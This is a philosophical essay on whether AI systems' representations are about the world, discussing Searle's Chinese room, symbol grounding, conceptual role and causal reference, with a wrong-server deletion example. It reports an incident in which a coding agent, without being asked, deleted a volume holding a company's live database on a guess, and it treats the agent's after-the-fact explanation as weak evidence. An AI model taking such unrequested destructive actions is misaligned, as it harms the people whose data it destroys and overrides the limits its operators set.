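# Whether an AI's representations are about the world, and what that means for trusting its plans

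## What it means for a plan to be about something

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for aboutness, the property a belief has when it concerns the weather, or a map has when it shows a town. They have long argued over where this property comes from, mostly with regard to human minds. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems write plans that mention particular machines, patients and cities, and some of these systems carry the plans out. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in such a system is itself about the machine or the patient, or whether only the people who read the plan connect it to them.

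An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. Suppose an engineer tells one to delete old files on a test server, which the company uses to try out changes before customers see them. The agent plans to list the files on the test server, pick out those older than ninety days, and delete them. But a settings file contains the wrong address, so the agent connects to the live server, which holds the customers' records. Each step runs without an error message, and the agent deletes the records.

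The plan could have been about either machine. The engineer named the test server, and the plan contains the words "test server", but the agent worked from the live server's file list and its commands went to the live server. Arguably, the plan by itself was about neither machine, and was about a server only in the sense that a person would read it that way. The choice affects what counts as the mistake. If the plan was about the test server, it was wrong about where its commands would go. If it was about the live server, the agent did what it had planned, and the mistake happened earlier. If it was about neither, the agent made no mistake, and its commands just didn't match what the engineer wanted.

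Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to its founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a test version of the software) when it hit a problem with a login credential. To fix it, the agent deleted a cloud storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, according to the reply reproduced in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

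It is tempting to read that reply as proof that the agent had the staging volume in mind all along. But the agent generated it after the event, in answer to a pointed question, and Live Science cautions that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them. It is weak evidence about what was going on inside the system when the command went out. (The cloud provider, Railway, said that it had restored the data.)

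### Content, reference and error

Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, calls "aboutness" the closest thing to a synonym for intentionality. His examples include a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, and the needle of a petrol gauge. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that an iceberg, unlike a belief about icebergs, is not about anything. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, claimed that all and only mental phenomena are directed towards an object in this way. He added in 1911 that the object need not exist, although the person thinking of it must.

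The word "intentionality" has no special connection with intending to do something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry warns against confusing the two. An intention to delete a file has intentionality, and so does the fear that somebody else will delete it.

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out. Content is what the word or thought conveys about that thing. Two descriptions can have the same reference but different content. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals but convey different things about them. In the server example, "the machine at the other end of this connection" and "the live server" picked out the same machine, but nothing in the agent's plan linked the two descriptions.

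How a target is identified matters more for plans than for actions. Dennett and Haugeland imagine a man called Jones who is also the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anybody thinks, but someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. Similarly, if the connected machine is the live server, anyone who deletes the machine's files deletes the live server's files. But a plan, like a hope, depends on how the planner identifies the target. An agent or a person can therefore destroy the live records while following a plan that nobody would describe as a plan to destroy them.

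A thought is normally about the thing itself. A belief that London is crowded, for example, is about the city, not somebody's idea of it. People can also have beliefs about things they have never encountered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of Ava, who has never seen the French politician Lionel Jospin but believes he is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, yet what makes it the belief it is seems to involve a relation to a man who may be far away. How an inner state can have such a relation is already a puzzle about people, before we consider machines. An agent that receives only text about a server is remote from it, but remoteness alone can't prevent its representations from being about the server, because Ava is remote from Jospin and her belief is still about him.

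A state misrepresents when it gets wrong the thing it is about. Smoke means fire in the sense that it regularly comes from fire. But when smoke from a theatre's smoke machine makes someone in the audience believe the building is burning, the belief is mistaken and the smoke is not. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that theories which try to build the content of mental states out of regularities like the one between smoke and fire have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. The server example raises the same difficulty, because all the agent's information about files came from the live server. For its plan to be wrong about the test server, something other than that information has to make the plan about the test server, and theories of how content gets fixed disagree about what that could be.

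### The map and the traveller

A road map of South Bend has black lines that stand for streets and a blue stripe that stands for the St. Joseph River. The lines do so because a mapmaker drew them for that purpose and drivers read them that way. If rain happened to wash the same pattern into a patch of mud, the mud would not be about South Bend. The map has derived intentionality: aboutness that a sign has because people use or interpret it in a certain way. Now take a traveller who has read the map and believes that there is a bridge ahead. Nobody has to interpret her belief for it to concern the bridge. It has, or seems to have, original intentionality, which is aboutness that a state does not borrow from anyone's interpretation or use. (The philosopher John Searle uses the word "intrinsic".)

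Speaks writes that there is widespread, though far from universal, agreement that language gets its aboutness in some way from the aboutness of mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts pictures and signposts in the same class as words.

A capacity for error does not by itself show that a thing has original intentionality, because maps can be wrong too. Dennett and Haugeland presents Dennett's example of a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. Sometimes it accepts a metal slug, which its owners count as an error. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama and uses it to collect quarter-balboas, which for some years had the same weight and thickness as quarters. Accepting a US quarter now counts as an error, though only people's use of the machine has changed and its mechanism is the same. The same argument could be made about an agent on the wrong server. If the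 right server and the wrong one had held files with the same names and dates, the agent's processing could have been identical on either, and one might say that only the engineer's purpose makes one run a success and the other a disaster.

Is an AI system more like the map or more like the traveller? Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia whose owners load it into a computer that answers typed questions. The obvious verdict is that the computer is still a tool, even if a naive user might take it for a thinking partner, and that its answers are about things only because people use it to find out about them. Dennett and Haugeland add that this line of thought, however persuasive, "is not really an argument", and they recommend denying that mental states have a special, original kind of intentionality. If they are right, the traveller differs from the map less than she seems to. Most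 of the dispute about AI takes place between these two positions. The intuition that a computer's states have only borrowed meaning is older than language models and isn't based on any study of them.

### Processing a plan and thinking of a server

Route-planning software can find the shortest way to a hospital by searching a table of distances, but few people would suppose it is thinking of the hospital. An ambulance driver who works out the same route is thinking of the hospital, and would be even if she had the address wrong. Thinking of something, in this sense, means being in a state directed at a particular thing. The processing that produces an output may or may not involve such a state.

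This pair of phrases is a plain way of putting the question, not an established technical distinction. The two aren't mutually exclusive, since brains process signals too. According to Speaks, the dominant view among recent philosophers is that original intentionality can be explained in more basic terms. In Jerry Fodor's words, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." On that view, thinking of a thing consists in some kinds of processing, and the dispute is over which kinds.

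In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Pepp's proposal that language models might achieve "basic reference" by processing their inputs and their own output. Pepp takes basic reference to be a capacity, more primitive than language, to think of a particular object or have it in mind. Millière and Buckner also mention Stoljar and Zhang's argument that language models cannot think about anything outside language. That argument leaves open that the models think about words, so an agent in the server example might be thinking of the phrase "test server" and not of any server.

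Discussions of AI often conflate four questions that can have different answers. One is whether the system's words refer to anything. The phrase "test server" in a printed manual refers to the test server even though the manual has no thoughts, so knowing that a system's words refer tells us very little about the system.

Another question is whether the system's internal states represent anything. Here too, the answer can be yes even if they don't represent the things its plan is supposed to be about. Millière and Buckner cite converging evidence that language models represent features of grammar, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Those are facts about language, and a model could represent the grammatical role of the word "server" without representing which server it has reached.

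A third, vaguer question is whether the system understands. Understanding might require some grasp of a deletion's consequences, for instance that a customer will arrive to collect a car and find no booking. Writers in different disciplines use "understanding" differently, and some disagreements about it are probably only about what the word means.

Another question is whether the system is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, treats consciousness and intentionality as separate unresolved issues, and observes that psychologists routinely study unconscious perception and attitudes. Searle, whose Chinese room thought experiment is the best-known case against understanding by symbol manipulation, holds instead that genuine intentionality requires consciousness. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers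 and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. If that consensus and Searle's condition are both right, it is unlikely that anything in these models is about a server except in the way a map is about a river. Without Searle's condition, the consensus leaves the question open.

### How a language model comes to act on a server

The agent in the example runs on a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers feed the network text, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The network can then continue text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations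 and on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools, so that some of the text it generates runs as commands and the results return to it as new input.

The first stage of training does not imply that the finished system only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". It ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. But the company's test server very likely never appeared in the training text. If the plan was about that particular machine, it must have been connected to it at least partly through the engineer's instruction and the agent's tools, and in the example the instruction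 and the tools led to different machines.

Giving a system tools also changes what is at stake. Millière and Buckner still judge agents built on language models to be more like passive tools than like actors that can directly affect the world. That may be a fair description of what these systems set out to do on their own, but as a description of their effects it fits badly with what happened to PocketOS. In practice, the important variable is autonomy, meaning how much a system may do without a person approving the step. An operator can grant a lot of autonomy to a system that never starts anything unprompted.

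A wrong map does little harm while the driver watches the road, because she compares it with what she sees and allows for the difference. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer people make that comparison before its plan takes effect. A plan works only if what it relies on matches the situation in which it is carried out. Having thoughts that are really about the server does not guarantee that match, since human engineers also type commands into the wrong window. But an engineer who is thinking of the test server can find out that she is connected to another machine, recognise her mistake, and stop. If an agent has states that are about the server in the same sense, it may be able to do the same, and developers may be able to find those states and check them. Without such states, all the checking against the world has to come from somewhere else.

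## The case that processing symbols is never about anything

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that running a computer program is not enough to give anything states about the world, however good the program's answers are. His example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that the man did not eat the hamburger, although they were not told this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they drew on stored information about restaurants. Searle rejected the further claim, which he called "strong AI", that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak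 AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol only by its shape. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a "script" (the background information), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he returns "answers".

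After a while the man gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. People also give him stories and questions in English, his native language, and his answers look equally good in both languages. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything that a program could give him for answering in Chinese, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, and it understands no more of the Chinese than he does.

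The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* holds that Searle's original argument, which was about understanding, does not directly support his later conclusions about consciousness and intentionality. This seems too strict for intentionality, because the abstract of his 1980 paper already states the conclusion in terms of intentionality, but the paper mentions consciousness only in passing.

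### Three premises

Searle later turned the story into a short argument, which appears in his 1984 chapter *Can Computers Think?* and again in Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*. It has three premises:

1. Computer programs are formal, or "syntactic".
2. Minds have contents, or "semantics".
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The first premise means that a program consists of rules for handling symbols regardless of what they stand for. A typical rule might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The 0 and the 1 need not stand for anything, and the same program can run on any hardware able to carry it. The second premise means that a thought has content that makes it about something, such as Kansas City. Few people would reject either premise.

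The argument depends mainly on its third premise, and Searle gives that premise an odd status. He calls it a conceptual truth in 1984 and true by definition "at one level" in 1990, and *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* calls it a simple logical truth. Yet he also says the Chinese room demonstrated it, and a definition shouldn't need a demonstration. If "syntax" just means symbols considered apart from any meaning, the premise is trivially true, but then the conclusion applies only to programs considered in the abstract. A running computer is a physical system in which some electrical states cause others, and it is often connected to things outside it. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

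Searle can answer that defenders of strong AI can't appeal to the physics of a particular machine, because they hold that the right program would produce a mind in any material, even old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills. I think this is a fair answer to strong AI. But even if a program is not enough by itself, it doesn't follow that a machine running one has no states about anything. In 1990 Searle accepts that he has not proved that computers cannot think, and he leaves open whether people could build thinking systems out of other materials. In 1980, though, he also claims that any intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of their programmers and users. That stronger claim is true only if nothing else about the machine, such as its construction, its history or its connections to the world, gives its states content. Several of the best-known replies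 to Searle propose something that might do this.

### The systems reply

Many critics concede that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. They say that the whole system understands it, and that he is only one part of that system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right outputs, and the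 original question was whether right outputs are enough. He adds that by this standard a stomach would understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

The memorising answer depends on the assumption that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland denies this because parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve one. David Cole points out that if people asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the replies wouldn't describe Searle or reflect his memories. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his not understanding it isn't evidence that nobody does. Roger Penrose, however, finds it very implausible that the man's work could produce a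 disembodied understanding that left no trace in his own consciousness.

The critics seem to have the stronger logical argument. Searle needed a case in which the program runs and nothing understands, but in his example we know only that the man doesn't understand. Still, the critics' reply gives no independent reason to think that the system does understand, so its defenders can point only to the quality of the answers.

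### The robot reply

Other critics suggest putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle points out that this concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. In *Can Computers Think?* he supposes that the robot picks up a hamburger, which causes the symbol for hamburger to arrive in the room. If he doesn't know what caused it to arrive, he can't learn what it means. He concludes that causal connections to the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

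Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs, but he rejected Searle's answer to the robot reply. He argued that Searle had shown at most that symbols can't be connected to the world in the right way through a man who doesn't understand them, which leaves open whether other connections would work. Searle's condition also looks too demanding for people, since a child can learn the word "dog" from meeting dogs without first representing how dogs affect her eyes.

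Around the same time, many philosophers were coming to think that words and thoughts get their reference partly from causal connections to things outside the thinker. Searle resisted this view, but it became widespread and has led many people to support the robot reply. But Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones, and there is still no agreed answer. Supporters of the reply also give up strong AI as Searle defined it, because they no longer claim that the program alone is sufficient.

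### The brain-simulator reply

Another objection to Searle is that a machine would understand a Chinese story if its program reproduced every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she understood it. In reply, Searle replaces the computer with a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and a man opens and closes the valves according to written instructions. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He says the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's ability to produce intentional states.

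The example no longer depends on what the man can tell us about his own understanding. It depends on our finding it hard to believe that pipes could understand anything. Paul and Patricia Churchland, writing in *Scientific American* in 1990, warned against trusting that reaction. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, and the waving was simply too slow to produce visible light. A brain simulated by hand would also run at a tiny fraction of the normal speed. (Tim Maudlin, who is otherwise critical of Searle, doubts that speed matters to whether a system thinks.)

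Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different problem for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. She would go on talking exactly as before. On Searle's view she would presumably stop meaning anything by her words at some point, but it is hard to see when, or how she or anyone else would notice.

Searle's general defence is that a simulation differs from the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anybody wet. But a computer that simulates a game of chess has arguably played one. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like chess, so the rainstorm example doesn't settle the question.

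### The other-minds reply

One objection to Searle is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so it can seem unfair to deny understanding to a computer that behaves just as well. Searle answers that the dispute is over what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do. The Chinese room is supposed to show that computation and correct output can both occur without understanding. He accepts that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved like a human, but he thinks we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

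The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be hasty. If real understanding need not affect behaviour, nobody can test for it, and natural selection could not have favoured creatures that had it over creatures that merely acted as if they did. This is a problem for Searle's position, although a property can exist even if we can't test for it.

Language models have weakened the other-minds reply too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models break the practical association between fluent language and the capacities that normally accompany it. The paper proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for perceiving a mind in linguistic patterns that are not sufficient evidence of one. On this account, a more consistent conversation might strengthen a false impression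 of a mind. A model's statements about itself are not good evidence either. In an exchange reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, and minutes later said that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension.

### What brains are supposed to have

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. His position, which he calls biological naturalism, is that brains produce intentionality by physical and chemical means, as other organs produce milk or bile. In the 1990 article he gives thirst as an example. The peptide angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, certain neurons fire, and the firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. He thinks all mental states come from specific neural processes in this way, though scientists have worked out few of the details.

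Searle argues that because brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Similarly, he says, an electric engine can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine only if it has at least the same power output. This inference rules out little. Electric engines burn no fuel, and for all Searle says, silicon might match the brain's powers in an equally different way. He calls it an empirical question whether Martians with different chemistry have intentionality.

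Engineers can measure the power output of an engine, but nobody knows how to measure the power to produce intentionality. Searle doesn't identify the property of brains that produces it. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that this property lies in the patterns of connection between neurons that carry out the right information processing, which is roughly what Searle's opponents already believed. Without a more specific answer, an engineer can learn from biological naturalism that a program alone won't suffice, but not what to look for in the hardware.

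Searle's later work ties intentionality to consciousness. In 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program is not sufficient for either. On his later view, an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind that could become conscious. A sleeping woman's belief that Paris is in France qualifies, because she could wake up and think it. If Searle is right, a computer that could never be conscious could never have states about anything, however it was connected to the world.

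Consciousness doesn't seem to be enough to give symbols meaning, however. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) describes a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts deliberately, but the signs mean nothing to him. The man in the Chinese room was already an example, since he is conscious while he handles the symbols. So even a conscious computer would need something more before its symbols meant anything to it. The term "causal powers" names that extra thing without explaining it.

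### A dictionary and an octopus

Two later arguments keep Searle's worry about symbols but do without his biology. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks us to imagine learning Chinese from nothing except a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. An English example makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a very small dictionary has these entries:

- server: a computer that supplies files
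- file: data that a computer stores
- computer: a machine that processes data
- data: what a computer processes

An English speaker can learn from dictionary entries because she already knows some of the words. If every word were replaced with an unfamiliar shape, looking up the shape for "server" would lead her to the shape for "computer", then to the shape for "data", then back to "computer". A larger dictionary would have longer loops, but if it has finitely many words and defines each one using the others, anyone who keeps looking up words must eventually return to one they have already seen. Codebreakers have sometimes deciphered unknown scripts from texts alone, but Harnad points out that they could do so because they already had a language and experience of the world.

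Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to things outside it. Harnad proposed that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to pick out things through the senses. On his account, a learner first forms internal copies of sensory patterns, then learns which features distinguish one category from another, and attaches names to the categories. Other symbols can get their meaning from definitions that use those names. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. Harnad thought that neural networks might be good at learning the distinguishing features. Philosophers now use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how the lists of numbers inside such networks get their meaning. Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply, but his proposal is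 close to the robot reply. By 2012 he was arguing that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well enough, and when the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply with the sort of praise her friend would have sent, though it doesn't know what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it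 has never learned what any of the words refer to.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text receives many forms but none of the intentions behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which intentions go with which forms.

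The bear is the weakest part of the case. Today's models would probably give the islander some sensible advice, because they were trained on far more text than two people could send down a cable, including plenty about bears and sticks. That doesn't refute the central claim that predicting form well is different from knowing what words are about. But without the octopus's failure as support, the claim depends on defining meaning as partly outside language, which some philosophers reject. The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller allow that other kinds of data, such as images or tests of what a piece of code should do, could supply part of the missing connection between words and what they are about.

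### Meaning as a role among concepts

According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's content depends on how it interacts with other concepts in reasoning, perception and decision. The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who understands it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B". It is hard to think of anything else she would need to know. The concept of a live server has a more complicated role. Someone who has it expects customers to depend on the machine, wants a backup before changing it, and treats a deletion there as more serious than one on a test server. Ned Block defended a version of this theory for human minds in the 1980s.

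Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this way. They observe that many meaningful words have no clear referent, and that people can have a concept without being able to say what it picks out. If meaning lies in the relations among concepts, then text can reveal much of it, because people's writing reflects those relations. They also say that one can't rule out meaning from a model's training data or objective alone, and would have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. On this view Harnad's loops are less of a problem, since the pattern of connections among the words is itself a source of meaning.

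One difficulty is holism. If every connection contributes to a concept's content, then any difference in belief produces a difference in meaning. An engineer who thinks test servers are wasteful would have a different concept of a test server from a colleague who likes them, and they could never strictly disagree about the same thing. Further training would likewise change all of a model's concepts. A defender can say that only some connections count, but it has proved very hard to say which. She can also say that people's concepts need only be similar, but then she has to explain how to measure similarity between two networks that may have no concept exactly in common.

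It is also hard to derive a belief's truth conditions, the conditions under which it would be true, from its role. Suppose a company has two servers, and every inference an agent makes about "the server" works equally well for either one. If only one machine holds a particular file, the belief that the server holds that file would be true of that machine and false of the other. The role doesn't settle which machine the belief is about. Block dealt with this by adding reference to role as a separate component of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore then asked what ensures that the two components match, and why a thought couldn't have the role of a belief about prime numbers and the truth conditions of a belief about water.

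Conceptual role therefore gives a plausible answer to part of Searle's argument. It explains how a system could grasp the difference between a test server and a live one without having encountered either, but not how a thought comes to be about a particular server. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) counts every relation among a system's own words and symbols as syntax and keeps the word "semantics" for relations between the system and the world. He would therefore say that conceptual role isn't semantics at all. On that usage, the disagreement with Piantadosi and Hill is partly about what to call meaning.

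### From the rule book to the trained network

Searle's 1980 paper was about programs written by hand, whereas a language model gets its abilities by training. He thought this made no difference. In his 1990 article he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English, each acting as one node in a neural network. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what any Chinese word means. He added that an ordinary step-by-step computer can compute any function a parallel network can, so one man with a rule book could do the work of the whole hall. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that no individual in it has, as brains do. Searle agreed that this was possible but said it would have nothing to do with computation.

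Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that training is what separates a language model from the man in the Chinese room. His rules turn one string of symbols into another, and nothing in the rule book links the symbols to meanings. A language model instead learns to place words in a kind of semantic space. In a simplified version with two dimensions, lethality and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, from the tiger, so the two small venomous animals are closer together. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and words with related meanings tend to end up near each other.

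This is good evidence against the view that a model is a list of rules for exchanging squiggles, but weaker evidence that the model's states are about animals. A person labelled one axis "speed" in the example, but nobody labels the axes in a trained network, and a critic can say that the positions only record how people use the words "tiger" and "scorpion". Nonzero anticipates this objection and points to models that also process images and can therefore identify an apple through a phone's camera. This repeats the robot reply. Searle would say that the camera supplies more symbols, and people who found that answer unconvincing in 1980 have no new reason to accept it.

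Krzanowski, on the opposite side, argues that training rewards statistical accuracy and never truth, and that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense. The second point is probably correct, but a child who heard only nonsense wouldn't learn to talk about the world either. This suggests that what a learner's words mean depends on what it learned them from, so a model trained on meaningful text could differ from one trained on gibberish. In the first point, he infers what a system can do from how developers trained it, which Millière and Buckner warn against. Krzanowski says that his description of the training objective is not meant to deny that models have representational structure, but he also says that they lack any representation of meaning. Rapaport compares describing a model as stitching words together according to probabilities to describing a person as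 firing neurons. Both descriptions could be accurate without showing that there is no meaning.

I think Searle is right that his argument carries over to language models, but it again shows only that we can't learn what the states are about from a formal description of the process. A man with enough paper could do a language model's arithmetic by hand and learn no Chinese from it. He would spend nearly all his time multiplying numbers, so his failure to find meaning in them would be even less informative than his failure to read the symbols in the original room. But a trained network also has a history, and often has connections to cameras, databases or servers. The only reason Searle's argument gives for thinking that these make no difference is his answer to the robot reply.

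### The wrong server

On Searle's view, the agent's plan in the server example was about neither the test server nor the live one. The model received the engineer's instruction and the list of files from the live server as symbols, and the commands it produced were also symbols. The words "test server" in the plan had only derived intentionality, as the lines on a map do. The commands affected the live server, but that doesn't make them about it, since rain that gets into a data centre also affects servers and isn't about anything. On this view, only the people who wrote the settings file and gave the agent access made mistakes.

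The other arguments in this family lead to less uniform conclusions. An agent that can list files and read the results has a kind of connection to a particular machine that the octopus never had to the islands' coconuts. Whether that connection counts as grounding depends on whether text returned by a tool can do the job Harnad gave to the senses. A defender of conceptual role could say that the agent understood what a test server is and had good reasons to think deleting files there was safe. But she would need something besides conceptual role to say which machine the plan was about.

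An engineer can't use any of this to estimate how often the agent will connect to the wrong server. The man in Searle's room gives answers as good as a native speaker's, so the argument doesn't imply that a system without understanding will perform badly. An agent also doesn't need to understand anything to avoid this accident. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the address in the settings file with an approved list and block the deletion if the address wasn't on it. If Searle is right, every safeguard inside the system works this way, without understanding, and people have to decide which comparisons it makes and make sure the approved list is correct.

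## The case that a model's words refer because human words do

Many philosophers of language think a speaker's word can refer to a person she knows almost nothing about, because of how the word reached her. On this view, a language model that knows nothing about servers might still produce words that refer to them. These philosophers therefore reject, at least for reference, the assumption in Searle's argument and the dictionary argument that meaning must lie inside whatever handles the symbols.

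### How a name reaches someone who knows nothing

Saul Kripke persuaded many philosophers to give up an older view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) describes a case like the ones he used. All Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one sentence, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He seems to have said something false about Peano, but on the older view he has said something true about Gödel, because Gödel is the only person who fits his description.

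Kripke's alternative is the causal theory of reference, which Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides into two parts. First, someone gives the name, either in the presence of the thing named, as parents do with a baby, or by stipulating that the name will apply to whatever fits a description. Then speakers pass the name on. In Kripke's example, a man has heard of Richard Feynman in the market place, but he can't remember who mentioned Feynman and would have trouble telling him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. The man still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because a chain of conversations leads from him back to Feynman.

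Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam thought this was partly because she defers to people who know about trees. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids because each community had learned the word from the liquid around it.

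Some philosophers still argue that descriptions determine what a name refers to. They might say that Luke thinks of Peano as the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen answer, following Kripke, that Peano's contemporaries could have called him something else and Luke would still be referring to him.

### From Luke to a language model

Luke has no experience of Peano, couldn't recognise him, and has only a false belief about what Peano did. If Luke can still refer to him, a model's lack of experience, skill or true belief can't by itself stop its words from referring. Luke does have a name with the right history, since whoever wrote the sentence he read got the name from somebody else, and so on back to Peano.

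Now suppose developers train a model on that same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the shapes of words don't determine what they refer to, but people produced the training text by using names to talk about things. If that history carries over to the model's output, a model that generates "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" has produced a false sentence about Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the same words, the trail wouldn't be about Peano, because nothing connects it to him. By the same reasoning, Bender and Koller's octopus could refer to coconuts without knowing what they are.

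Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the history carries over depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant way. They count its ability to converse as some evidence that it does, but don't claim to have a decisive argument. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If he learned to write competent messages, most people would say that he had joined our speech community and that his word "Peano" referred to Peano.

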